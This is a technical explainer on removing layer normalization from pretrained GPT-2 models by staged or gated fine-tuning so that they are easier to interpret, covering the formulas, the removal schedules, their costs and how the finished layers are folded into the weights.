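# Removing layer normalization from pretrained transformers by fine-tuning

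## What does normalization do in a transformer, and why remove it?

Layer normalization rescales a vector of numbers inside a neural network to a standard size before the next layer uses it. Almost every large language model applies it, or a close variant, separately to each token (a word or piece of a word) at many points in the network. Engineers adopted it because it makes training faster and more stable. But it also makes trained models harder to analyze in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its individual components and the connections between them.

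A model might need normalization during training but not afterwards. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed every normalization layer from GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, while training the model a little further. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters. Both papers report only a small loss of performance on most of the text they tested.

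### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token's vector separately, using many simple non-linear units called neurons. Both kinds of layer read the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and write to it by adding their output. So at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

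After the last block, one more matrix (the unembedding) turns the stream into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The usual measure of performance is cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability, in nats, that the model gives to the token that came next. The original GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.10 on the web text that Baroni and colleagues used for validation. For comparison, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0.

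The additive structure makes transformers look tractable. If the stream is a sum and the final readout is a matrix, then the logits are also a sum, with one term for each component that added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the whole network into a sum of end-to-end paths, such as "embedding, then this attention head, then unembedding", and study the paths one by one. A head is one of several independent units in an attention layer. For a one-layer model that has only attention, the sum consists of one direct path plus one path for each head. To do this, they had to set normalization aside and deal with it in an appendix.

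### The formulas, and where GPT-2 applies them

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the original operation, LayerNorm (LN). For a vector $x$ with $H$ entries,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}x_h,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(x_h-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ (the gain) and $\beta$ (the bias) are learned vectors, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are computed from only the vector being normalized.

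Many newer models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute. It skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}x_h^2}$$

When the entries of $x$ average to zero, the two divide by the same number and agree exactly, apart from the bias. (Heimersheim writes both formulas with the same $\sigma$, which is right only in that case.)

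GPT-2 has one LayerNorm before each attention layer, one before each MLP layer, and a final one before the unembedding. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks and therefore 25 LayerNorms. The residual stream stays unnormalized, and each layer gets a normalized copy. The first transformers instead normalized the stream itself, between the blocks.

For example, let $x=(4,0,-2,-2)$, which has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt6\approx2.45$. The table compares LayerNorm, with its gain set to 1 and its bias to 0, with a fixed scale, which divides every input by the same constant (here 2).

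| Input | Standard deviation | LayerNorm output | Output with a fixed scale of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ = (4, 0, −2, −2) | 2.45 | (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82) | (2, 0, −1, −1) |
| $x$ doubled: (8, 0, −4, −4) | 4.90 | (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82) | (4, 0, −2, −2) |
| $x$ halved: (2, 0, −1, −1) | 1.22 | (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82) | (1, 0, −0.5, −0.5) |
| $x$ plus (0, 0, 6, −6): (4, 0, 4, −8) | 4.90 | (0.82, 0, 0.82, −1.63) | (2, 0, 2, −4) |

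LayerNorm keeps the vector's direction and discards its length, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, whereas under the fixed scale the output would double. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states more generally that the outputs always lie on an ellipsoid, and that for RMSNorm the learned gain alone determines which one.

### What folds into the weights and what doesn't

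Most of the LayerNorm formula is harmless from an interpretability point of view, because it is a fixed affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and neighbouring weights can absorb it. Write $z$ for the standardized vector $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, and suppose the next layer multiplies by $W$ and adds $b$. Then

$$W(\gamma\odot z+\beta)+b=\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)z+(W\beta+b)$$

so a new weight matrix and a new constant do the work of the gain and bias. The final normalization takes slightly more care in GPT-2, which uses one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. Anyone who folds the gain in there has to store a separate copy first.

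Mean subtraction is also a fixed linear map, even though the mean differs from token to token. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by $I-\frac1H\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of all ones. This matrix removes a single direction, the one in which all entries are equal. Since every layer in GPT-2 reads the stream through a LayerNorm, no layer uses that direction, and one can remove it earlier by centring the weights of everything that writes to the stream. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks in general. If the upstream linear layers have centred weights, their outputs and the sums of those outputs have zero mean, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm without changing the model's predictions. This fails if, for example, a non-linear function sits between the linear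 layer and the normalization. Their goal is speed, and they gain 2% to 12% when running the trained model.

No fixed matrix can reproduce the remaining step, division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on the vector being divided. Batch normalization, the older method that LayerNorm replaced in transformers, gathers its statistics over many training examples and uses stored constants at inference, so the whole operation can be folded into the adjacent weights. LayerNorm still computes $\sigma$ from each vector at inference, as it does in training.

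### Why training uses it

Ba and colleagues observe that each layer has to learn while the layers beneath it keep changing. A change in one layer's output tends to shift all the inputs of the next layer together, and fixing the mean and variance of those inputs limits the disruption. They also point to recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. The activations in these networks tend to grow or shrink with each step, so the gradients (which determine how training adjusts each weight) explode or vanish. Normalization cancels any rescaling that affects all of a layer's inputs equally.

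Ba and colleagues also describe how normalization automatically reduces the effective learning rate. As a weight vector grows, $\sigma$ grows with it, and an update of the same size changes the vector's direction less. This argument assumes that normalization comes after the weights. GPT-2 normalizes the input before the weights, and Ba and colleagues note that the underlying invariance fails in that arrangement. Normalization still gives every layer in GPT-2 an input of standard size, however large the residual stream has become. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) studies this placement and finds, in theory and in experiments, that gradients at the start of training neither explode nor vanish. With the original placement, training needs a warm-up period of small steps.

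Zhang and Sennrich suspected that mean subtraction was dispensable, and tested this with RMSNorm, which omits it. On English–German translation with a recurrent model, LayerNorm and RMSNorm each cut the number of training steps to convergence by about half compared with no normalization. On the 2014 test set, they scored 22.6 and 22.4 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), against 21.7 for the unnormalized model. RMSNorm also worked well on image classification, image–caption retrieval and question answering. The division therefore seems to provide most of the benefit in training, but it is also the part that can't be folded into the adjacent weights.

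These arguments all concern training, however. Exploding gradients don't affect a model whose weights are no longer being updated, so the reasons for normalizing during training give little evidence about whether a finished model depends on normalization.

### Why interpretability researchers object

Heimersheim sorts the complaints into three groups, one of which is about reading the logits. If the unembedding acted on the stream directly, a researcher could multiply a single attention head's output by the unembedding matrix to get that head's exact contribution to every logit. The final normalization prevents this because the divisor depends on everything else in the stream. Heimersheim quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who called this difficulty "reason #78 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm". Suppose the stream is the vector $x$ from the table and one head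 wrote half of it, (2, 0, −1, −1). Removing that head's output halves $x$, but LayerNorm maps the halved vector to the same output as before, so no logit changes. Under the fixed scale, removing it subtracts the head's output divided by 2, (1, 0, −0.5, −0.5), from the normalized output.

Another complaint is that normalization makes paths through the model hard to separate. Elhage and colleagues explain that, once the foldable parts are removed, each normalization multiplies every path running through it by $1/\sigma$, a factor that varies from token to token. Paths that share the same normalizations remain comparable, but paths through different layers pick up different factors, and there is no simple way to say which matters more. The factor also creates dependencies between components. In the last row of the table, a layer has added (0, 0, 6, −6) to the stream. The first entry is unchanged,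 but its normalized value falls from 1.63 to 0.82. Baroni and colleagues point out that each component therefore affects almost every component after it, which complicates the search for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for some behaviour.

Another reason to remove layer normalization is that nobody knew whether it was itself computing something. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ is non-linear, so it could in principle perform computation usually attributed to neurons. Heimersheim cites toy models by Winsor (2022) in which LayerNorm was the only non-linearity, and a suggestion by Stolfo and colleagues (2024) that language models use it to regulate how confident their predictions are. If that's right, an analysis that ignores $\sigma$ leaves out part of the model's algorithm.

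Removing the layers provides some evidence about this last worry but doesn't settle it, since a model that can learn to do without normalization may still have been using it before. Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the retitled version on the site of the ICLR machine-learning conference, claims only that it is "not essential at inference", which fits the evidence better.

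### Freezing the scale

Most researchers work around the problem by running the model on a prompt, recording $\sigma$ at each normalization layer for each token, and treating the recorded values as constants while they trace each component's contribution to the logits. Some use an average over several prompts instead. With $\sigma$ held constant, the layer is affine and can be folded into the neighboring weights, and the logits are again a sum of the components' contributions. Baroni and colleagues call this the most common approach, and Heimersheim lists three interpretability papers from 2023 and 2024 that rely on it.

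There are decent reasons to think the approximation is often fine. The divisor is the same for every entry of a token's vector, so it preserves proportions. In GPT-2 it also varies little from one token to the next, except at the first position in a prompt and at the marker that separates documents, where it is much larger. The derivative shows where the trouble lies. For a vector with zero mean, and ignoring $\epsilon$,

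$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)=\frac1\sigma\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{H\sigma^2}\right)$$

Zhang and Sennrich derive the same matrix for RMSNorm. Freezing the scale keeps $I/\sigma$ and drops the second term, which cancels any change along $x$. The approximation is therefore good for small changes at right angles to the stream and bad for a component that makes up a large share of it. The head that wrote half of $x$ is the extreme case. The frozen calculation attributes half of the output to it, but removing it has no effect. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues report an average error of about half the true effect.

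A model whose normalization scale is constant doesn't need this approximation. Its normalization layers are exactly affine, so they can be folded into the neighbouring weights, and the path-by-path analysis of Elhage and colleagues works without a variable factor on every term. Heimersheim proposes using such a model as a standard subject for interpretability research, as GPT-2 Small has been so far. Previously, the only language transformers without normalization were tiny, such as a four-layer model by Nabeshima (2024). Elhage and colleagues had suggested training with batch normalization instead, but Baroni and colleagues report that it performs worse than LayerNorm in language models.

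The exact answers are about the altered model, and Heimersheim acknowledges not knowing whether findings would transfer back to the original. A finished GPT-2 also stops working if all of its scales are replaced at once with constants, the recorded averages. The model has to adapt through further training, so Heimersheim removed the layers one at a time.

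## How is normalization removed one layer at a time?

Heimersheim replaced the standard deviation in one normalization layer of GPT-2 Small with a constant, trained the model for a few more steps so that its weights adapted, and then did the same to the next layer. Switching every layer at once makes the loss either become undefined or stay far above 20 permanently. A model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens the same probability would have a loss of only 10.8, so a loss of 20 means that the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. Switching the layers in stages also made the loss jump, sometimes to about 20, but more training brought it back to roughly its original value.

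### What the switch does to a token

With $z$ still standing for the standardized vector and $c$ for the constant that replaces $\sigma$, the layer's output changes as follows:

$$\gamma\odot z+\beta\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{\sigma}{c}\,(\gamma\odot z)+\beta$$

For a token whose standard deviation $\sigma$ equals $c$, nothing changes. If $\sigma$ is twice $c$, the next layer receives an input twice as large as the one it was trained on (apart from the bias). So the damage depends on how much $\sigma$ varies between tokens and how sensitive the next layer is to the scale of its input.

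In an MLP layer, the input goes through non-linear neurons, so doubling the input doesn't necessarily double the output. In an attention layer, each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The product of one token's query and another token's key gives an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then writes a weighted average of the values into the residual stream. Leaving biases aside, the fixed scale multiplies the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ by $\sigma_i\sigma_j/c^2$ and the value of token $j$ by $\sigma_j/c$.

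Heimersheim found that freezing the scale of the value input disturbed the model more than freezing the scale of the query and key inputs. Heimersheim doesn't explain the difference, but the formulas suggest a possible reason. A wrong attention score only redistributes attention, because the weights still add up to one, whereas an oversized value goes into the residual stream at its full size.

The constant $c$ doesn't have to be exactly right. The learned gain $\gamma$ multiplies the same numbers that $c$ divides, so only the ratio $\gamma/c$ matters, and fine-tuning can adjust $\gamma$ to correct a constant that is too large or too small for all tokens alike. Adjusting the gain can't restore a separate scale for each token, so the rest of the model has to compensate, either by producing vectors of more uniform size or by becoming less sensitive to differences in size.

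### The 2024 procedure for GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim measured the constants on 16 prompts from OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. Each layer gets two averages, $\bar\sigma_0$ over the first token of each prompt and $\bar\sigma$ over all the remaining tokens. $\bar\sigma_0$ therefore averages only 16 measurements per layer, and Heimersheim lists collecting more data as an improvement for future work.

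The first position needs its own constant because its vector is typically about ten times as long as the others, as Baroni and colleagues find in GPT-2 models with normalization. Dividing it by the ordinary average would give the next layer an input nearly ten times the usual size. Heimersheim also used $\bar\sigma_0$ for the end-of-text token that separates documents, but only at the value inputs, where this exception was necessary.

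In each GPT-2 block, a single LayerNorm supplies the queries, keys and values. Heimersheim treated it as two layers with the same input, so that the queries and keys could switch to the fixed scale while the values still received a normalized vector. GPT-2 Small therefore has 37 pieces to replace rather than 25: three in each of its 12 blocks, plus the final normalization. The usual order is:

1. the inputs to the MLP layers, from the first block to the last;
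2. the query and key inputs, in the same direction;
3. the value inputs;
4. the final normalization;
5. the exceptions for end-of-text tokens, and then those for the first position.

Removing the final normalization late keeps the unembedding's input at a standard size while the earlier blocks adjust. The result also depends on the last item on the list, because a layer with two constants is not a single affine map. Which constant applies depends on the token's position or identity, and a fixed weight matrix cannot absorb that dependence. The layer can be merged with its neighbours only once every token uses $\bar\sigma$.

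Heimersheim added up the gradients from 10 batches of 48 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, before updating the weights, so each training step covered 491,520 tokens. The base learning rate was $6\times10^{-4}$. Some runs kept it constant, while others raised it gradually over the first 100 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve set to reach $6\times10^{-5}$ at step 2,000. A typical run of about 1,000 steps used roughly 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

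### Five schedules compared

Heimersheim tried many timetables and published five, labelled v1 to v5. In the table, a single number is the step at which all 12 blocks switched, and a range means that the blocks switched one after another.

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP inputs | 50 | 50 | 200–640, every 40 | 200–420, every 20 | 180–290, every 10 |
| Query and key inputs | 50 | 100–320, every 20 | 680–1,120, every 40 | 440–660, every 20 | 300–520, every 20 |
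| Value inputs | 50 | 350 | 1,160–1,270, every 10 | 680–1,010, every 30 | 540–650, every 10 |
| Final normalization | 300 | 400 | 1,640 | 1,040 | 660 |
| End-of-text exceptions | 200 | 500 | 1,740 | 1,060 | 680–900, every 20 |
| First-position exceptions | 200 | 700 | 2,040 | 1,160 | 920–975, every 5 |
| Learning rate | constant | constant | constant | warm-up, then decay | warm-up, then decay |
| Steps reported | 850 | 1,000 | 2,450 | 1,200 | 1,100 |

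The most abrupt schedule, v1, did worst. It switched all 36 pieces inside the blocks at step 50, and its validation loss never fell below 3.1 afterwards, while the other four runs ended between 3.000 and 3.014. Freezing everything at once destroys the model, but v1 recovered. At step 50, it still had its final normalization and its special constants for unusual tokens, and at least one of these probably protected it during the disruption.

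In v5 every removal happens at a different step, to spread out the disruption as much as possible. This avoided large spikes in the loss, but v4 finished slightly better. Heimersheim suspects that the removals in v5 still followed one another too quickly. A longer schedule alone didn't help much either: v3 took 2,450 steps, or about 1.2 billion tokens, and ended within 0.005 of v2, which took 1,000 steps.

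I wouldn't read much into the order of the best four. Each result comes from one run, and v4 and v5 changed the learning-rate schedule as well as the timetable, so a difference of 0.01 could come from either change or from chance.

### The 2025 protocol

Baroni and colleagues kept the order of removal and the split between query-key and value inputs but changed how the constants are chosen. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them the size of the residual stream, so an average measured beforehand can be out of date by the time a layer switches. In v4, for example, the last value input switches only at step 1,010.

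They call the fixed-scale layer FakeLN:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{1}{BS}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sigma_{b,s}$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of the vector at position $s$ of sequence $b$, and $\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is its average over a batch of $B$ sequences with $S$ positions each. Each layer remains an ordinary LayerNorm until its turn to be removed, and Baroni and colleagues recompute $\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$ on every batch until then. When they remove it, they fix $\bar\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$ at the current value of $\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$. The switch therefore changes almost nothing for a token whose $\sigma_{b,s}$ is average.

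For GPT-2 Large and XL they smooth the estimate with an exponential moving average. After each batch $t$, the running value becomes

$$m_t=\alpha\,m_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{\mathrm{avg},t}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that one unrepresentative batch can't move the constant very far. Baroni and colleagues explain that the batches for Small and Medium are large enough to give reliable estimates without smoothing. Their own settings make this look like only part of the story. Large processes 28 sequences at a time and Medium only 22, and all four models accumulate gradients from just over 500 sequences per step. The larger models may simply tolerate a poor estimate less well.

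The published schedules also have no stage for special constants, so every token in a layer gets the same $\bar\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$ from the start. The first position hardly influences this average, since a token with ten times the usual standard deviation raises the mean of a 1,024-token sequence by less than 1%. The constant therefore suits ordinary tokens but is far too small for the first one. To deal with this, Baroni and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that penalizes differences in standard deviation between tokens throughout fine-tuning.

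For a model with $L$ blocks, numbered from $l=0$ to $L-1$, the whole protocol runs as follows:

1. Start fine-tuning on OpenWebText with all normalization layers active and the auxiliary loss switched on.
2. On every batch, update the average standard deviation of each layer that is still active.
3. At step $s_{\mathrm{MLP}}+l\,g_{\mathrm{MLP}}$, replace the LayerNorm before the MLP in block $l$ with FakeLN, using the current average as its constant. Here $s_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the starting step for the group and $g_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the gap between blocks.
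4. Do the same for the query-key inputs, and then for the value inputs, with a starting step and a gap for each group.
5. Replace the final normalization, one value-input gap after the last value input.
6. Keep fine-tuning until the chosen checkpoint.

The next table gives the settings for each model size. Each group's starting step is followed by its gap in brackets. The token count is the number of tokens per step times the number of steps to the released checkpoint.

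| | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Pieces to replace | 37 | 73 | 109 | 145 |
| First MLP input (gap) | 20 (2) | 20 (2) | 30 (4) | 50 (4) |
| First query-key input (gap) | 44 (2) | 68 (2) | 174 (4) | 242 (4) |
| First value input (gap) | 68 (3) | 116 (3) | 318 (6) | 434 (6) |
| Final normalization | 104 | 188 | 534 | 722 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
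| Minimum learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |
| Length of schedule, in steps | 300 | 500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Released checkpoint | 300 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
| Tokens to checkpoint | 157 million | 259 million | 310 million | 413 million |
| GPU hours, LN-free model | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 26 |
| GPU hours, vanilla control | 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 14 |

These gaps are short. In GPT-2 Small, training removes all 37 pieces within 84 steps, while v4 took 960 steps to remove the same pieces and the special constants. Two steps cover only about a million tokens, so the model probably hasn't fully recovered from one removal before the next. It seems to adapt to a series of small changes in quick succession. Baroni and colleagues warn that short gaps can make training unstable, while long ones waste computation.

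The schedule for Large and XL runs to 1,200 steps, but their released checkpoints come from steps 600 and 800. These models trained for only 66 and 78 steps after the final normalization was removed, compared with 196 for Small and 312 for Medium. If the cosine decay covers the whole schedule, the learning rate at those two checkpoints was still about 0.00017 and 0.00004, well above its planned minimum. The four released models therefore differ in recovery time as well as size.

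### What it costs

Baroni and colleagues conclude that the data needed for removal grows more slowly than the number of parameters. XL has about 12 times as many parameters as Small, and its checkpoint was fine-tuned on 2.6 times as many tokens. But those totals partly depend on when the researchers decided to stop. Up to the last removal, XL needed about 373 million tokens and Small about 55 million, a ratio of nearly 7. This is still below 12, so the conclusion holds on either count for these four models.

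Some of that advantage comes from how the schedule works. The number of removals depends on the number of blocks, and XL has only four times as many blocks as Small. Most of its extra parameters come from wider layers, which add no removals. The other factor is the gap, which doubled between Medium and Large. Four hand-tuned schedules aren't enough to tell whether it would have to keep growing in a much larger model.

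Computing time grows faster, from 1.5 GPU hours for Small to 26 for XL. Removal took 23% to 86% longer than the vanilla control, depending on the model. The hours are only a rough guide to scaling, because Small and Medium ran on GPUs with 80 GB of memory and Large and XL on GPUs with 180 GB. They also cover only the final runs, and Baroni and colleagues say that Large and XL needed considerable, expensive tuning of the settings.

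For GPT-2 Small, the newer protocol uses about a third as many tokens as a typical 2024 run, but the time falls only from two hours to one and a half. One likely reason is gradient checkpointing, which Baroni and colleagues used for Small and Medium. It saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when calculating the gradients, so each token takes longer to process.

### Folding the finished layers into the weights

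At the end of fine-tuning, the next layer's weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$ can absorb the whole of each FakeLN, including the division. With $C=I-\frac1H\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ for the mean subtraction, the new weights are

$$W'=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}}\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C,\qquad b'=W\beta+b$$

Researchers can already fold everything except the factor $1/\bar\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$ into an ordinary GPT-2. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices use one constant and the value matrix uses another, but this adds no operations to the model after folding.

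For example, if the fixed scale is 2, the gain is 1 and the bias is 0, FakeLN turns $x=(4,0,-2,-2)$ into (2, 0, −1, −1). A neuron with weights (2, 1, 0, 1) then computes the weighted sum 4 − 1 = 3. Folding the layer subtracts the average weight, 1, from each of the neuron's weights and divides the results by 2, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). Applied directly to $x$, these new weights give 2 + 1 = 3 again. They also reproduce the mean subtraction because they sum to zero, so adding 5 to every entry of $x$ still gives 3.

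The same formula folds the final normalization into a separate copy of the unembedding matrix. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias term, so a fully folded version needs one to hold $W\beta$.

Standard GPT-2 software computes a standard deviation at every usual LayerNorm position, whether or not the model needs one. To work around this, the 2024 release sets the normally tiny $\epsilon$ to $10^{12}$ and multiplies the gain by $10^6$. The variance of any real activation is negligible next to $10^{12}$, so the layer always divides by almost exactly $10^6$, and the enlarged gain cancels this division. The LayerNorm code still runs, but the result is a linear map to within rounding error, so users can load the model without custom code.

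Heimersheim published the training code and several fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Small on Hugging Face, with instructions for loading them into the interpretability library TransformerLens. Baroni and colleagues released an LN-free model and a vanilla fine-tuned control for each of the four sizes. Each control trained for the same number of steps and with the same learning-rate schedule as its LN-free counterpart, but it kept its normalization and trained without the auxiliary loss. A difference between the two models could therefore come from either removing normalization or adding the auxiliary loss.

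### How far can the gaps shrink?

Removing normalization strictly one layer at a time may be more cautious than necessary. Baroni and colleagues report, in their discussion of future work, that they could shorten the gaps between removals for the MLP and query-key inputs, and that in some runs they removed each of these kinds of normalization from all blocks at once. Only the value inputs always needed gaps between removals.

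The older results fit the first part of this remark. In v2, Heimersheim switched all 12 MLP inputs at step 50 and still ended close to the best run. But v2 also switched all 12 value inputs together, at step 350, without lasting harm, probably because it still had separate constants for first-position and end-of-text tokens at that point. The 2025 protocol has no such constants. If this explanation is right, normalization can be removed from all value inputs at once as long as those tokens get special treatment, and the 2025 protocol needs gaps partly because it dropped the constants.

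The schedule for XL would be much shorter if it kept gaps only between the value-input removals. The MLP and query-key stages take up 384 of the 672 steps between the first and last removals, so removing each of those groups at once could save more than half of that period, minus any extra time the model needs to recover from two larger disruptions. The value stage would still take 288 steps, and longer in models with more blocks.

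Heimersheim also suggested a more gradual switch, which uses a mixture of $\sigma$ and $\bar\sigma$ in the formula and slowly raises the share of the constant during fine-tuning, but explored it only briefly in the 2024 paper. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) develops a gradual method of this kind. It uses a single gate to phase out all the internal normalization layers together, so it needs no layer-by-layer schedule.

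## Can every layer be phased out at once?

Switching all of GPT-2's normalization layers to a fixed scale in a single step destroys the model, but phasing them out together over 75 steps or more can work. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) do this with TaperNorm, a layer that starts as ordinary normalization and ends as multiplication by fixed numbers. They used it to fine-tune the four GPT-2 models and to train small models from scratch, phasing out normalization during training.

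### The gate

TaperNorm computes two versions of its output and mixes them. For a model that uses RMSNorm, the formula is

$$\mathrm{TaperNorm}(x;g)=g\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma$$

The first term is RMSNorm. The second multiplies the vector by a constant $c$ and a second learned gain $\tilde\gamma$, neither of which depends on the token. Each layer has its own $c$, $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, but all the tapered layers share the gate $g$, which follows a preset schedule from 1 to 0. This changes each layer from exactly RMSNorm at $g=1$ to a linear layer at $g=0$.

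GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, so its version, TaperLN, also subtracts the mean and adds the bias:

$$\mathrm{TaperLN}(x;g)=\beta+g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma$$

Here $c$ multiplies the vector, so it corresponds to one divided by a fixed scale. When $g=0$, $\tilde\gamma=\gamma$ and $c=1/\bar\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$, TaperLN is the same function as the FakeLN layer of Baroni and colleagues, so the two methods produce the same kind of layer through different procedures.

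### From warm-up to folding

Training begins with a warm-up at $g=1$, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged. During the warm-up, each layer keeps running averages of the two quantities used to choose $c$.

**Calibration.** At the end of this phase, each layer sets $c$ so that the fixed branch matches the normalized branch as closely as possible, measured by the squared difference. For LayerNorm, let $B=(x-\mu)\odot\gamma$, so that the normalized branch is $B/\sigma$. The error to minimize is an average over tokens:

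$$J(c)=\mathbb E\left\|\frac{B}{\sigma}-cB\right\|^2=\mathbb E\frac{\|B\|^2}{\sigma^2}-2c\,\mathbb E\frac{\|B\|^2}{\sigma}+c^2\,\mathbb E\|B\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$c^\star=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\|B\|^2/\sigma\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|B\|^2\big]}$$

This is an average of $1/\sigma$ that gives more weight to tokens with long vectors. If the gain is 1, then $\|B\|^2$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$, and the formula becomes $c^\star=\mathbb E[\sigma]/\mathbb E[\sigma^2]$. The corresponding fixed scale, $1/c^\star$, is always at least the plain average of $\sigma$ that Baroni and colleagues use, and the difference grows as $\sigma$ varies more between tokens.

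GPT-2's unusually long first vector can make this difference noticeable. Suppose a sequence has 1,023 tokens with a standard deviation of 1 and a first token with a standard deviation of 10. The plain average of the standard deviations is 1.01, whereas least squares gives a fixed scale of about 1.09. With the least-squares scale, the fixed branch would make ordinary tokens about 8% too small and the first token still about nine times too large. The method can tolerate such an error because $\tilde\gamma$ keeps training and can correct any mismatch that all tokens share.

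The running averages start at zero, which would make early estimates too low. The method corrects this by dividing the running average after $n$ observations by $1-(1-r)^n$, where $r$ is the weight of each new observation. The weight is 0.01 in the runs from scratch and 0.1 in the GPT-2 runs, which have only 20 to 50 steps before the gate starts to close.

The layer copies its gain $\gamma$ into $\tilde\gamma$ and freezes $c$. Until then, $\tilde\gamma$ does not affect the output because its branch is multiplied by $1-g=0$. Both gains remain trainable after the copy, and the fixed branch starts from the scaling the model already uses.

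**Decay.** The gate then follows half a cosine wave from 1 to 0. If it starts to close at step $k_0$ and finishes at step $k_1$, its value at step $k$ is

$$g(k)=\frac12\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(k-k_0)}{k_1-k_0}\right)$$

The gate $g$ changes slowly at the start and end, and fastest in the middle. While $\tilde\gamma$ still equals $\gamma$, the layer's output (apart from the bias) is the normalized output multiplied by $g+(1-g)c\sigma$, so as the gate closes, the size of each token's output changes linearly with $g$ from its normalized value to its fixed-scale value.

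For example, suppose two equally common tokens are $x=(4,0,-2,-2)$ and $2x$, with standard deviations of 2.45 and 4.90. Least squares gives $c=0.245$, or a fixed scale of $1/c=4.08$. The table shows the size of each output relative to LayerNorm's output.

| Gate $g$ | Output for $x$ | Output for $x$ doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
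| 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

An abrupt switch would take the model from the first row to the last in one step. With the gate, the weights can adapt to each small change before the next one.

**Folding.** Once $g$ reaches 0, the layer no longer uses $\sigma$ and can be folded into the next layer's weights, as with FakeLN, but with $c$ in place of $1/\bar\sigma_{\mathrm{avg}}$ and $\tilde\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$. Folding is impossible at any nonzero $g$ because the output still contains a term divided by $\sigma$. Each layer also computes both branches during the decay, so any saving in computation comes only after the decay ends.

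### A different mixture from the one proposed in 2024

Heimersheim suggested a gradual switch that mixes $\sigma$ with the constant inside the normalization formula, whereas TaperNorm mixes the outputs of the two versions of the layer. If the constants match, both methods start and end with the same layer, but the layers in between can be very different.

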